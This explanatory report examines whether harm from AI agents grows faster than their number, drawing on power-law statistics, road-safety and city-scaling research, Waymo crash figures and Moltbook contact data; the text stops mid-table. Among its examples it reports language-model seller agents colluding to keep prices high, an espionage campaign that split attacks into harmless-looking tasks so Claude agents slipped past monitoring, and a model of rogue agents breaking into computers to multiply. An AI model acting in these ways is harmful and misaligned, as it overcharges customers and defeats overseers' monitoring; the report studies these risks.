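# Measuring whether harm grows faster than the number of AI agents

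## The question as a curve of harm against the number of agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running software, trading or posting, with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools for sending emails, browsing the web, executing code and making payments. *How are AI Agents used?*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives roughly this description, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty prominent agents, instead uses a working test. To qualify, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its own tools, have write access to a computer and cope with loosely specified instructions. The index also notes that an agent can do harm directly, for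 example by breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot often does damage only when a person acts on its output.

The number of agents is rising quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. *Agent Adoption* (2025), by the market researcher IDC, forecasts more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, forty times the 2025 number. Such forecasts are often wrong about the amount, but even a much smaller increase raises the practical question of whether ten times as many agents would mean ten times the harm.

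### Total harm, harm per agent, and one agent more

A power law makes the question precise:

H = a·N^β

Here N is the number of agents, H is the total harm in a fixed period, a is a constant that sets the overall level, and the scaling exponent β sets the shape of the curve. Harm grows in proportion to the number of agents when β = 1, faster (superlinearly) when β is above 1, and more slowly (sublinearly) when β is below 1. Urban researchers use the same form, with population in place of N and wages, patents or miles of road in place of H. Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, points out that anyone who knows β and the value at one size can compute the value at another without knowing a, since H₂ = H₁·(N₂/N₁)^β.

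Suppose 1,000 agents running at once cause 10 incidents a month. With 10,000 agents the formula gives about 63 incidents if β is 0.8, 100 if β is 1, and 158 if β is 1.2. The table extends these three curves and adds a fourth, invented for comparison, with a threshold. On the fourth curve, each of the first 5,000 agents adds 0.01 incidents a month, and each agent after that adds 0.05.

| Agents running at once | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 | Threshold at 5,000 |
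|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 36 | 50 | 69 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 100 | 158 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 398 | 1,000 | 2,512 | 4,800 |

No single exponent describes the last column. Barthelemy's "local exponent", the value of β that links one pair of points, is log(H₂/H₁) divided by log(N₂/N₁). On the threshold curve it is exactly 1 between 1,000 and 5,000 agents, about 2.6 between 5,000 and 10,000, and about 1.2 between 10,000 and 100,000. Extrapolating from the first range, where growth is exactly proportional, would give 100 incidents at 10,000 agents, but the curve has 300. Real data can be similarly ambiguous. An earlier analysis of railway stations in UK cities found β = 1, but Barthelemy showed that the counts are also consistent with a line that starts at about 30,000 inhabitants, with no stations below that size.

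People confuse total harm, harm per agent and marginal harm. Harm per agent is H/N, which equals a·N^(β−1) under the power law. Marginal harm is the amount that one more agent adds. It is the slope of the total harm curve, which under the power law is β times the harm per agent.

Total harm and harm per agent can move in different directions. With β at 0.8, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 cuts the monthly rate per agent from 0.010 incidents to about 0.006. An operator could truthfully report that agents had become more than a third safer while total incidents rose sixfold. With β at 1.2, the gap between average and marginal harm matters more. At 10,000 agents, the average is about 0.016 incidents per agent, but the next agent adds about 0.019. If the agents are all alike, the new agent directly causes 0.016 of that, and the remaining 0.003 is extra harm that its presence causes among the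 10,000 agents already running. The new agent's owner, who monitors only that agent, cannot see this extra harm.

Harm per agent, the figure most people would use to compare a large fleet of agents with a small one, is a fair basis for comparison only if total harm grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2010) makes the same point about per-head rates in cities. Crime in US cities grows faster than population, with an exponent of about 1.15, so each doubling of population goes with a per-head rate about 11% higher. (The paper gives 15% per doubling, a little more than its exponent implies.) A big city therefore looks dangerous on a per-head ranking partly because it is big. When Bettencourt and colleagues compared each city with what its size would predict, New York came 267th of about 360 metropolitan areas for violent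 crime. If harm from agents grew the way crime does, a company with 10,000 agents would have a higher rate of harm per agent than a company with 1,000, even if it ran them equally well.

### What the number of agents counts

So far N has meant the number of agents running at once, and the arithmetic depends on that definition. N could also mean the number of agents installed, whether or not they are active, or the number working together within one system. The choice can change N by orders of magnitude.

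Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an extreme case. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz got into its database and found about 17,000 human owners behind them, or 88 agents per person (*Hacking Moltbook*). A few days later the advertised figure had passed 1.6 million. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million of them. Nobody could check how many of the rest were agents, since a person with a short script could post as one. The horizontal axis of a harm curve for Moltbook could therefore show 17,000, 600,000 or 1.6 million, depending on whether it counts human owners, registrations other than Nagli's, or all registrations.

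Even with honest counts, N can grow in several ways, and there is no reason to expect one curve for all of them.

When growth comes from separate deployments, more companies and people each run their own agent. If those agents never interact, the natural guess is that harm grows in proportion to their number. But they may still fail together. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the thirty agents in their index depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the paper behind AISI's post, *How are AI agents used?* (2026), warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Such a shared flaw doesn't necessarily make average harm grow faster than the number of agents. If there is a fixed chance each year of a flaw that hits all N agents, expected harm is still proportional to N, but most years are quiet and an occasional year is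 very bad.

Adding agents inside one system is a different kind of growth, because these agents pass work to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising such teams with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator that checked the work before combining it amplified them 4.4 times. Two systems with the same number of agents could therefore lie on quite different curves. Such teams are already large. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents through collective rewards, describes a group of about ten thousand concurrent agents that OpenAI set to work on a famous mathematical problem. Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) treats a controller and its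 internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system, so a controller with ninety-nine subagents is N = 1 by that rule and N = 100 by a simple headcount.

Finally, each user may run more agents. The curve could flatten if most of the extra agents sit idle, or steepen if one person now supervises eighty-eight agents with the attention that used to go to one.

Changes in how much each agent does complicate all of these. IDC predicts that between now and 2027, the use of agents at the world's largest companies will rise tenfold and the load of calls on the underlying models a thousandfold. Suppose each call carried the same tiny risk and no call affected any other. Harm would then be proportional to calls, so it would rise a thousandfold while the number of agents rose tenfold. β would be 3, even though the agents had only become busier. This is the reason to measure exposure, the amount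 of agent activity during which harm could occur, alongside N.

Research on cities has had the same problem. In *Scaling*, Louf and Barthelemy (2014) grouped one dataset of carbon dioxide emissions from transport in the United States by two official definitions of a city. Emissions per head rose sharply with population under the "urban area" definition but fell slightly under the "metropolitan statistical area" definition. The exponent went from above 1 to below 1 even though the underlying emissions were the same. Louf and Barthelemy thought that, without a model of the mechanism, we can't conclude anything about whether big cities are greener.

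### What total harm counts

The vertical axis has the same problem. H may be the number of incidents or the total losses, and the two can have different exponents. Total losses are the number of incidents times the average loss, so the exponents of those two factors add. If incidents grow in proportion to N while the average loss grows as N^0.2, total losses grow as N^1.2, and a regulator who only counts incidents would see a straight line.

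Moltbook shows how much the two measures can differ. Wiz traced the exposure to one misconfigured database, which would count as a single event in an incident register. It exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens (each enough to take over an agent's account), 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations, a few of which contained passwords to unrelated services. If the site had held ten times as many agents behind the same faulty setting, there would still have been one incident, but with ten times as many tokens exposed. Between those two sizes, the exponent is 0 if harm is measured in incidents and 1 if it is measured in tokens.

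Different kinds of harm are even harder to place on a single axis. *How are AI agents used?* separates misuse by criminals, agents' own mistakes and misalignment, and structural harms that come from many agents replacing people, such as web pages growing more alike because agents edit so many of them. It describes structural harms as still mostly theoretical. If one appeared at some large N, H might not include it because nobody had been counting it, or there might be no sensible way to express it in the same units as thefts and deleted files.

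### Why the shape matters

Developers test agents in much smaller numbers than the public encounters. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. Even results from isolated tests are often unavailable. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the thirty agents they studied.

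A test on a single agent can estimate a but not β, because 1 raised to any power is 1. A test on one group of fifty can't estimate β either, because different pairs of a and β can give the same harm at that size. Testing two group sizes gives an exponent for the range between them, but applying it outside that range is a guess. The further the extrapolation, the more an error in β matters. An error of 0.2 puts a tenfold extrapolation out by a factor of 1.6, and an extrapolation from one agent to IDC's billion out by a factor of 63.

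Some researchers test more than one group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a study of how agents give in to majority opinion, ran its main experiments with groups of 50, then repeated the measurement with three models at sizes from 20 to 500. The pull of the majority held steady or grew slightly as groups got larger, so the result for 50, if anything, slightly understates the pull in larger groups. This is useful evidence about groups of 500 but much weaker evidence about groups of 50,000.

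Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a small test would mislead. They model rogue agents that break into computers in order to start more agents. The model tracks the size of that population rather than the harm it does, so its curve is related to the harm curve but not the same. With the values they chose for illustration, a population of 16 shrinks and one above about 463 grows without limit. By their formula, a joint break-in succeeds about 8% of the time with 8 agents and 10% with 16, a difference that an ordinary round of tests could easily miss. Growth begins when the success rate reaches 20%. They do not argue that any existing population is near such a point, but they note that OpenAI's published data on teams of agents doing cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on mathematics.

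The shape of the curve also matters for choosing how to reduce harm. Making every agent half as harmful halves H whatever the value of β. Halving the number of agents divides H by 1.7 if β is 0.8 and by 2.3 if β is 1.2, so limiting the number of agents is relatively more effective when harm grows superlinearly. Near a threshold, halving the number could reduce harm by a much larger factor than either of these.

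There are four views of how harm grows with the number of agents. The first is that harm grows in proportion to use or more slowly, since each agent brings a roughly fixed risk and operators learn to contain it. The second is that harm grows faster than the number of agents because agents interact. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The third is that the kind of harm changes past some number of agents. Its proponents can cite *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), in which simulated groups settled into predictable collective outcomes above a critical size. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that apparent acceleration is often a statistical artefact. In the city data analysed in *Is this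 scaling nonlinear?* (2016), the conclusion about whether the scaling exponent β differs from 1 depended, in extreme cases, on what the analyst assumed about random fluctuations.

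## The view that harm stays proportional to use, or grows more slowly

Suppose every agent has the same small chance p of causing an incident in a given month, and this chance doesn't depend on how many other agents are running. With N agents running, the expected number of incidents is N·p, so β is 1. The expected number stays proportional to N even if the agents tend to fail together, as they would if they shared a model with a flaw.

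Whether agents fail independently affects how much the monthly count of incidents varies around its average. If they do, and p is small, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A fleet that averages 100 incidents a month will usually have between 80 and 120, and a fleet that averages 10,000 will usually stay within 2% of its average. Under this model, a larger fleet does more harm, but an insurer can predict the total with a smaller percentage error.

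The model fits a lot of what agents do. Suppose one agent books a flight while another, at a different company, reformats a spreadsheet. It is hard to see how the spreadsheet agent could make the booking agent more dangerous, yet anyone who expects harm to grow faster than the number of agents has to explain how it would.

People seldom argue for proportional growth outright. More often they assume it by comparing fleets on incidents per mile or per hour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports crashes per million miles, because more driving brings more collisions and a raw count could rise while the rate was falling. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's mileage as the exposure base for insurance in the same way. Jacobsen (2003), in *Safety in numbers*, described proportional growth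 as the common wisdom about collisions between cars and people on foot or on bicycles. Jacobsen compared it with billiards, where doubling the balls on the table would double the collisions. (The comparison needs the number of cars to stay fixed. On an actual billiard table, twice as many balls make about four times as many pairs that could collide.)

### Testing for proportional growth

A count regression can check the assumption:

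log E[H] = a + β·log N

H is the number of incidents in a period, E[H] is its expected value, and a is now the logarithm of the constant in the power law. The null hypothesis is β = 1. Reporting a rate per agent means assuming β = 1 before looking at the data.

If 10,000 agents running at once cause 12 incidents in a month and a separate fleet of 100,000 causes 150, the estimate of β is log(150/12) divided by log(10), or about 1.10. For a Poisson count, the variance of the logarithm is roughly one divided by the count, so the standard error of β is √(1/12 + 1/150)/ln 10, or 0.13. The 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.35, which includes 1, so the data are consistent with proportional growth even though the larger fleet has a 25% higher rate per agent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small count of 12 incidents in the smaller fleet. With 120 and 1,500 incidents, the estimate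 would be the same, but the interval would shrink to 1.02 to 1.18, which excludes proportional growth.

Failing to reject β = 1 only weakly supports it. Extrapolating from the original two fleets to a million agents would give 1,500 incidents a month under proportional growth, but the interval runs from about 1,000 to 3,400.

Real counts also vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, since operators differ and some incidents come in batches. The usual remedy is negative binomial regression, which raises the variance from μ to μ + αμ², where μ is the expected count and α measures the extra variation. If the underlying rate typically varies by 30% between fleets for reasons unrelated to size, α is 0.09 and the interval in the example widens to roughly 0.65 to 1.54. Two fleets are too few to estimate α, so a real test needs many fleets of different sizes, or one fleet over many periods.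 These methods apply to the number of incidents, and heavy-tailed losses are harder to test.

### Safety in numbers on the road

The oldest evidence for slower growth comes from cars. In 1949 the statistician Reuben Smeed related annual road deaths D to the number of registered vehicles V and the population P of a country:

D = 0.0003·(V·P²)^(1/3)

With population fixed, deaths grow with the cube root of the number of vehicles, so β is one third. Doubling the vehicles raises deaths by 26% and cuts deaths per vehicle by 37%. The formula has not held over time, because it requires deaths per person to rise whenever vehicles per person rise, and in many countries deaths per person have fallen instead.

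*Contextualising Safety in Numbers*, a study of cycling in Britain, treats Smeed's finding as an early case of what researchers now call safety in numbers, where the risk per person falls as more people use a mode of transport. The best-known evidence comes from Jacobsen, who fitted the power law to injuries or deaths among pedestrians and cyclists in 68 Californian cities, 47 Danish towns and up to 14 European countries. The exponents were all between 0.13 and 0.58, and Jacobsen summarised them as 0.4. At that value, a town that doubles its walking has 32% more injuries, and each walker's risk drops by about a third.

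Jacobsen thought drivers' behavior was the most likely cause, because it seemed unlikely that people walk more carefully when there are more of them, whereas drivers slow down when they see many pedestrians. For harm from AI agents to grow more slowly than their use, the people and institutions around them would have to adapt similarly. Banks might check payments more closely once agents make many of them, and users who have seen an agent delete a folder might stop giving agents access to everything.

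Data that follow one country over time are much less consistent. For British cyclist deaths, the exponent was 0.41 from 1950 to 1973 but 1.5 from 1984 to 1999, when cycling declined and deaths declined faster, so each kilometre became safer. In the Netherlands, the exponent was −1.9 between 1980 and 1998. Cycling increased while annual deaths fell from 426 to 194, but the country was also working to make cycling safer during that period. An exponent from a time series includes the effects of everything else that changed.

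Critics' more basic objection is that injuries per cyclist falls automatically as the number of cyclists increases, unless injuries increase just as fast, because the number of cyclists is the denominator. Elvik (2013) demonstrated this with random numbers. He invented 159 pedestrian crossings and gave each random volumes of pedestrians and cars and a random number of accidents from 0 to 10. When he plotted accidents per pedestrian against pedestrians per car, risk appeared to fall steeply as pedestrians per car increased. It still fell, but less steeply, when he plotted it against the number of pedestrians. Waymo warns of a related problem with measuring injured people per mile. The rate will seem to fall as a driverless fleet grows, because two of the fleet's cars will more often be in the same crash, which adds the miles of both cars but only one set of injuries.

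Elvik's advice is to regress counts on counts. This removes the division but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a regression on his random numbers would give an exponent near 0, which looks like an extreme case of safety in numbers. In general, errors in N pull the estimate of β towards zero. Suppose harm is exactly proportional to the number of agents, the fleets in a study typically differ in size from the middle one by a factor of three, and the recorded sizes are typically wrong by a factor of 1.8. The regression will then give a β of about 0.8. The registration figures for Moltbook were wrong by a larger factor than 1.8. The simple version of the complaint doesn't apply to Jacobsen's exponents, which come from injuries rather than rates, but they rely on rough measures of walking and cycling. For the Californian cities, Jacobsen used journeys to work as a stand-in for all trips.

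Elvik also separated two effects that people often run together. He analysed 159 real crossings in Oslo with negative binomial regression, using the volumes of cars and of pedestrians as separate variables. For accidents related to the crossings, the exponent was 0.53 for cars and 0.76 for pedestrians. Each is below 1, so extra pedestrians make the others safer if traffic stays the same. Elvik calls this partial safety in numbers. But the exponents add up to 1.29, so doubling both cars and pedestrians multiplies accidents by about 2.4. For all accidents near the crossings, the exponents were 0.59 and 0.31, which add up to 0.90, and safety in numbers was complete. In most of the earlier studies he tabulated, the sum was above 1. (Smeed's exponents, one third for vehicles and two thirds for people, add up to exactly 1.)

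The distinction matters for agents because the number of agents and the number of parties they deal with could both grow. While agents deal mainly with people and ordinary websites, whose number is roughly fixed, a partial effect would be enough to keep harm growing more slowly than the number of agents. If agents come to deal mainly with other agents, both numbers grow together, and the growth of harm depends on the sum of the exponents.

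According to *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed*, a later meta-analysis by Elvik and Goel consistently found safety in numbers on roads, but researchers understand the mechanisms too poorly to call the relationship causal.

### Waymo's crash rate as its fleet grew

Driverless taxis have the best exposure data of any AI agents, because Waymo publishes its mileage and US regulators require it to report crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites the comparison with human drivers after 7.1 million Waymo miles, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported the one after 96 million. The other comparisons come from Waymo's own updates.

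| Driverless miles to date | Injury crashes compared with human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% fewer | *Where ADS Crashes Differ* |
| 96 million (June 2025) | 80% fewer | Understanding AI |
| 170.7 million (December 2025) | 82% fewer | Waymo |
| 220 million (March 2026) | 82% fewer | Waymo |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | 82% fewer | Waymo |

At the last of these mileage totals, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo's crash rate fell from 20% to 18% of the human rate while its total mileage rose 38-fold. Measured relative to the human rate, crashes therefore grew in proportion to mileage raised to the power of about 0.97.

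Each total is cumulative, so it could hide a recent change. Subtracting the December 2025 figures from the June 2026 ones isolates the latest 100 million miles. If the human rate was the same in both periods, Waymo's reduction over those miles was between 81% and 83%, before allowing for chance. The fleet was driving many more miles by then. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* gives a total of 56.7 million miles at the end of January 2025, which implies about 8 million miles a month over the following five months. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month.

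Understanding AI reported 34 crashes that set off an airbag in Waymo's first 96 million miles, and Waymo's later rate implies about 45 in the next 175 million. The rate fell from 0.35 to 0.26 per million miles. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of a little over half to a rise of 13%, so the underlying rate may not have changed.

Waymo's five service areas provide another test. Their mileage ranges from 8.6 million in Atlanta to 92.1 million in Phoenix, and their injury-crash rates range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. A Poisson regression of crashes on miles across the five areas gives a β of about 0.96, with an interval of 0.70 to 1.22. Allowing for extra variation between cities widens the interval to roughly 0.6 to 1.3.

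None of these estimates gives reason to doubt proportional growth, but they can't isolate the effect of fleet size. Waymo kept changing its software and moved into new cities, and federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, as Waymo (2025) recorded in its release notes. Better software could have offset a rise in risk from a larger fleet. The fleet was also probably never dense enough to show such a rise. Waymo notes that people drive billions of miles in the cities where it operates, so its cars still meet human drivers far more often than they meet each other. The data are good evidence about agents that seldom interact, but proportional growth was already most plausible for those agents.

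### Price collusion with more sellers

Some harms may shrink as agents multiply. In some simulated societies, a fixed number of harmful agents has a weaker effect when the population is larger. In a market, where N is the number of agents selling and the harm is what customers overpay, there is a well-known reason to expect the harm to shrink as N grows. Sellers who all keep prices high earn more than sellers who compete, but each is tempted to undercut the rest. This temptation is stronger with more sellers, because each has a smaller share of the high-price profits to lose and more customers to win from rivals.

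Calvano et al. (2020) tested this with Q-learning, in which simple programs learn what prices to set by trial and error. They measured collusion by profit, where 0% is the profit under full competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with language-model sellers that all used the same DeepSeek model and were told to value future profits. They ran ten trials at each market size, each lasting up to 1,000 rounds.

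| Sellers | Share of the monopoly gain, Q-learning (Calvano et al.) | Price above the competitive level, language models (Keppo and colleagues) | Rounds until collusion settled (Keppo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 64% | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 56% | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | not tested | 3% | never |

The Q-learning figures probably overstate the decline in collusion. A program's table of possible situations grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to more than 750,000 with four, and Calvano et al. did not at first give the programs extra time to explore it. When they increased exploration in the three-seller market, collusion rose from 64% to about 75%. Some of the apparent benefit of competition therefore came from slow learning, which better algorithms would remove.

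With language models, collusion had almost disappeared by five sellers, but it didn't decline steadily. The overcharge rose by more than half between two and three sellers, a local exponent of about 1.2, then fell sharply between three and five. Someone who tested only the two smallest markets would have wrongly concluded that harm grows faster than the number of agents, because total harm was lower with five sellers than with two.

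The number of sellers may matter less than which model they use. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) kept the number at four and varied the models, using the cheapest one from each of four companies. Markets of four Claude sellers captured 79% of the monopoly gain and markets of four Gemini sellers 72%, both well above the 56% that Calvano et al. found with four Q-learners. DeepSeek sellers reached 24%. GPT sellers' prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, the highest in the experiment and above the 2.05 a monopolist would have charged. These prices drove buyers away, so the sellers earned less than they would have under competition, and their markets had no collusion as measured by profit.

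Mixing models did not reliably help either. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92%, higher than with either model alone, while markets with one seller of each kind averaged 2%. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) also found prices above the competitive level in markets where several language-model firms chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. The large and mid-sized firms restricted output, while some small ones produced more than the competitive amount. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) traced differences in pricing to how sellers set up their agents. Agents that saw rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised a range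 of prices, moved towards competition.

Adding agents reduces collusion in some models and set-ups, but only when the new agents are extra competitors in the same market. The number of agents can also grow as they spread to new markets. If they take over pricing in ten times as many two-seller markets, the total overcharge should rise about tenfold, even if adding sellers to each market would have reduced collusion.

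Agents can also replace human sellers in a market of fixed size. Werner (2025) varied the size of the market and the number of firms using a pricing algorithm. In two-firm markets, prices stayed level or rose as more firms used the algorithm. In three-firm markets, algorithms weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. Lee cites similar field evidence from a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

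## The view that harm outpaces numbers because agents interact

At the German petrol stations, pricing software did no measurable harm until both rivals had it. People who expect harm to grow faster than the number of agents think that many harms will work this way, and that testing agents one at a time will miss them.

In its report, the Cooperative AI Foundation sorts these harms by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The foundation also warns that errors tolerable in one agent could compound across a network, and that a group could acquire dangerous capabilities that none of its members has.

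Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute describe how agents might depend on each other inside a single company. For example, a personnel agent processes a new employee, an IT agent grants access to computers and a finance agent sets up the salary. If the personnel agent misreads the job title, the other two will give the employee the wrong permissions and the wrong pay even though they do their own work correctly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach every agent.

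Some of this has already happened. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Anthropic's model Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the tasks were parts of an attack.

These examples show that interaction can cause harm, but not how fast such harm grows with the number of agents. The espionage campaign would have worked just as well however many unrelated agents were running elsewhere. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) agree that well-behaved agents can take part in harmful cascades, but note that a catalogue of failures can't be used to determine whether a risk appears only in populations above a certain size. Inferring a β above 1 from the fact that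 agents interact takes a further argument, the simplest of which is based on the number of pairs of agents.

### Counting pairs

A population of N agents contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. If every pair has the same small chance of a harmful interaction each month, harm from interactions grows almost exactly as the square of N.

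Agents also cause p·N incidents on their own, as in the proportional model, so the total has two parts:

H = p·N + q·N(N − 1)/2

Here H is the expected number of incidents a month and N is the number of agents running at once. Suppose p is 0.01 and q is one in a million. Then 1,000 agents cause 10 incidents a month on their own and 0.5 through their interactions, while 100,000 agents cause 1,000 incidents on their own and 5,000 through their interactions. Someone who measured β between 100 and 1,000 agents would get 1.02 and reasonably conclude that harm grows in proportion to the number of agents. Between 100,000 and a million agents, β would be 1.93. People who hold this view can therefore accept Waymo's steady crash rate and say that its cars are still too sparse for interactions between them to add many crashes.

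The argument is weakest in assuming that every pair of agents interacts. In a large population, most pairs will never exchange a message, read each other's output or compete for the same resource. The same reasoning applied to groups of three would also imply an implausible thousandfold increase in harm when the number of agents rises from 100 to 1,000, because the number of possible groups rises from 161,700 to about 166 million.

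If each agent instead deals with 20 others, however many exist, then 100 agents have 1,000 contacts between them and 1,000 agents have 10,000. Contacts and harm both grow in proportion to the number of agents.

Real populations may fall anywhere between these cases. Let the average number of contacts per agent grow as N^θ. The total number of contacts then grows as N·N^θ, or N^(1+θ). If each contact carries the same expected harm, and harm from contacts dominates the total, then

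β = 1 + θ

θ is about 1 when every agent meets every other, and 0 when each agent has a fixed number of contacts. A θ of 0.12 would mean that ten times as many agents do about 13 times the harm.

θ here covers only contacts between agents, so it depends on whether new agents replace people or enlarge the market. Suppose a market has 100,000 traders, each making 20 trades a day with partners chosen at random. If 1,000 of the traders are agents, about 100 trades a day have an agent on both sides. If 10,000 are agents, about 10,000 trades do. Ten times as many agents have a hundred times as many contacts with each other, so θ is 1, although no trader is any busier. Once agents have replaced all the people, adding more agents enlarges the market and θ drops to 0. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects agents to meet each other more as people deploy them more widely. Replacing people with agents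 is one way this could happen without any agent seeking out more contacts.

### Density-dependent and frequency-dependent transmission

Disease ecologists have the same problem when they model how an infection spreads. In density-dependent transmission, each animal meets more others when more live in the same area. The number of new infections per day is c·S·I, where S is the number of susceptible animals, I is the number of infected ones and c is a constant. In frequency-dependent transmission, each animal meets a fixed number of others, so its risk depends on the share that is infected, and new infections are c·S·I/N, where N is the total number of animals. Ecologists often use the density-dependent model for airborne infections in crowds and the frequency-dependent one for sexually transmitted infections, since an animal's number of partners doesn't grow in proportion to its population.

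If 10% of the animals are infected in both a herd of 1,000 and a herd of 10,000, the density-dependent model predicts a hundred times as many new infections in the larger herd, while the frequency-dependent model predicts ten times as many. An ecologist would need data from herds of different sizes to tell the models apart, because each has a constant that can be adjusted to fit data from a single herd equally well.

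Agents could follow either pattern. The personnel agent passes work to the same two colleagues whether its company runs ten agents or ten thousand, so its θ is 0. Agents that read a common message board are exposed to everybody who posts there, which is closer to density dependence. But a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so exposure should eventually level off. Researchers can't determine θ by reasoning about agents in general, so they have to measure it in each setting.

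### Phone contacts and crime in cities

The best measurements of θ come from data on people. Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2012), in *The scaling of human interactions with city size*, analysed 15 months of mobile phone records from Portugal and counted two people as contacts if each had called the other. The total number of contacts grew as city population to the power of 1.12, so θ was 0.12. They equate this with 12% more contacts per person for each doubling of population, but the exponent implies about 9%. A resident of Lisbon had about twice as many contacts as a resident of Lixa, a town of 4,000. Also counting unreturned calls raised θ to 0.24. Landline records from British cities gave values between 0.08 and 0.14.

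Alencar, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data*, found a θ of 0.19 from 3.1 billion call records in Brazil's hundred largest cities. The average user had about 10 contacts in São Paulo and about 7 in Belém, which has roughly an eighth as many people.

These values depend on how cities and their populations are defined. When Schläpfer and colleagues grouped the Portuguese data into nine large urban zones, θ fell to 0.05, and its interval reached zero. *Wandering in cities* (2015), a review of urban theory, calls this compatible with proportional growth but notes that nine points are too few to decide. In Brazil, the contacts in the sample grew with an exponent of 1.15 against the number of phone users but 1.49 against the number of residents, because the operator had more users per resident in larger cities. Alencar and colleagues corrected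 for this in their estimate. Comparing contacts on one agent platform with the number of agents installed everywhere would create the same problem.

Crime is the best-known harm that grows faster than population, with an exponent of about 1.15. Schläpfer and colleagues cite the same typical exponent for wages, patents and some contagious diseases. At that value, a city ten times as large has about 14 times the crime, far less than the roughly 100 times expected if crime grew in proportion to the number of pairs of people.

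The theory behind these figures is that crimes, inventions and infections all come from encounters between people. If so, the crime exponent should be about 1 + θ, and its value of 1.15 is close to the 1.12 from Portuguese phone data. Schläpfer and colleagues also simulated an infection spreading along the phone network, and its speed grew as city population to a power between 0.11 and 0.15.

The match is weaker evidence than it may appear. The crime figures discussed earlier come from the United States, and the exponents predicted from the phone data range from 1.05 to 1.24 depending on the country, the type of call and the definition of a city. Phone calls mostly connect friends, relatives and colleagues, and seldom connect burglars with their victims. Schläpfer and colleagues left open whether more contact causes more crime, and critics dispute the city exponents on statistical grounds.

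### Contacts on Moltbook

The nearest thing to a measurement of θ for agents comes from Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) lists the number of active agents and links between them for 11 of the site's first 12 days, counting a link whenever one agent commented on or replied to another. On the first day, 19 agents had 59 links, or about 3 per agent. On 31 January, 6,753 agents averaged more than 9 each. On the two busiest days after that, when around 20,000 or more agents were active, the average was between 5 and 7.

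A power law fitted to all 11 days gives a θ of 0.11, almost the same as for Portuguese phones. But this depends on the first two days, when only 19 and 205 agents took part. Without them θ is about −0.2, and from 31 January on it is about −0.3, so each agent had fewer contacts on busier days. The early rise may reflect the site starting up, and the later fall may reflect newcomers who posted once or twice and left. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of the comments in the period.

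| Population | What counts as a contact | θ | Contacts per person or agent when the population is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese cities | Calls in both directions | 0.12 | 1.3 times as many |
| Portuguese cities | Calls in either direction | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| Nine Portuguese urban zones | Calls in both directions | 0.05 | 1.1 times |
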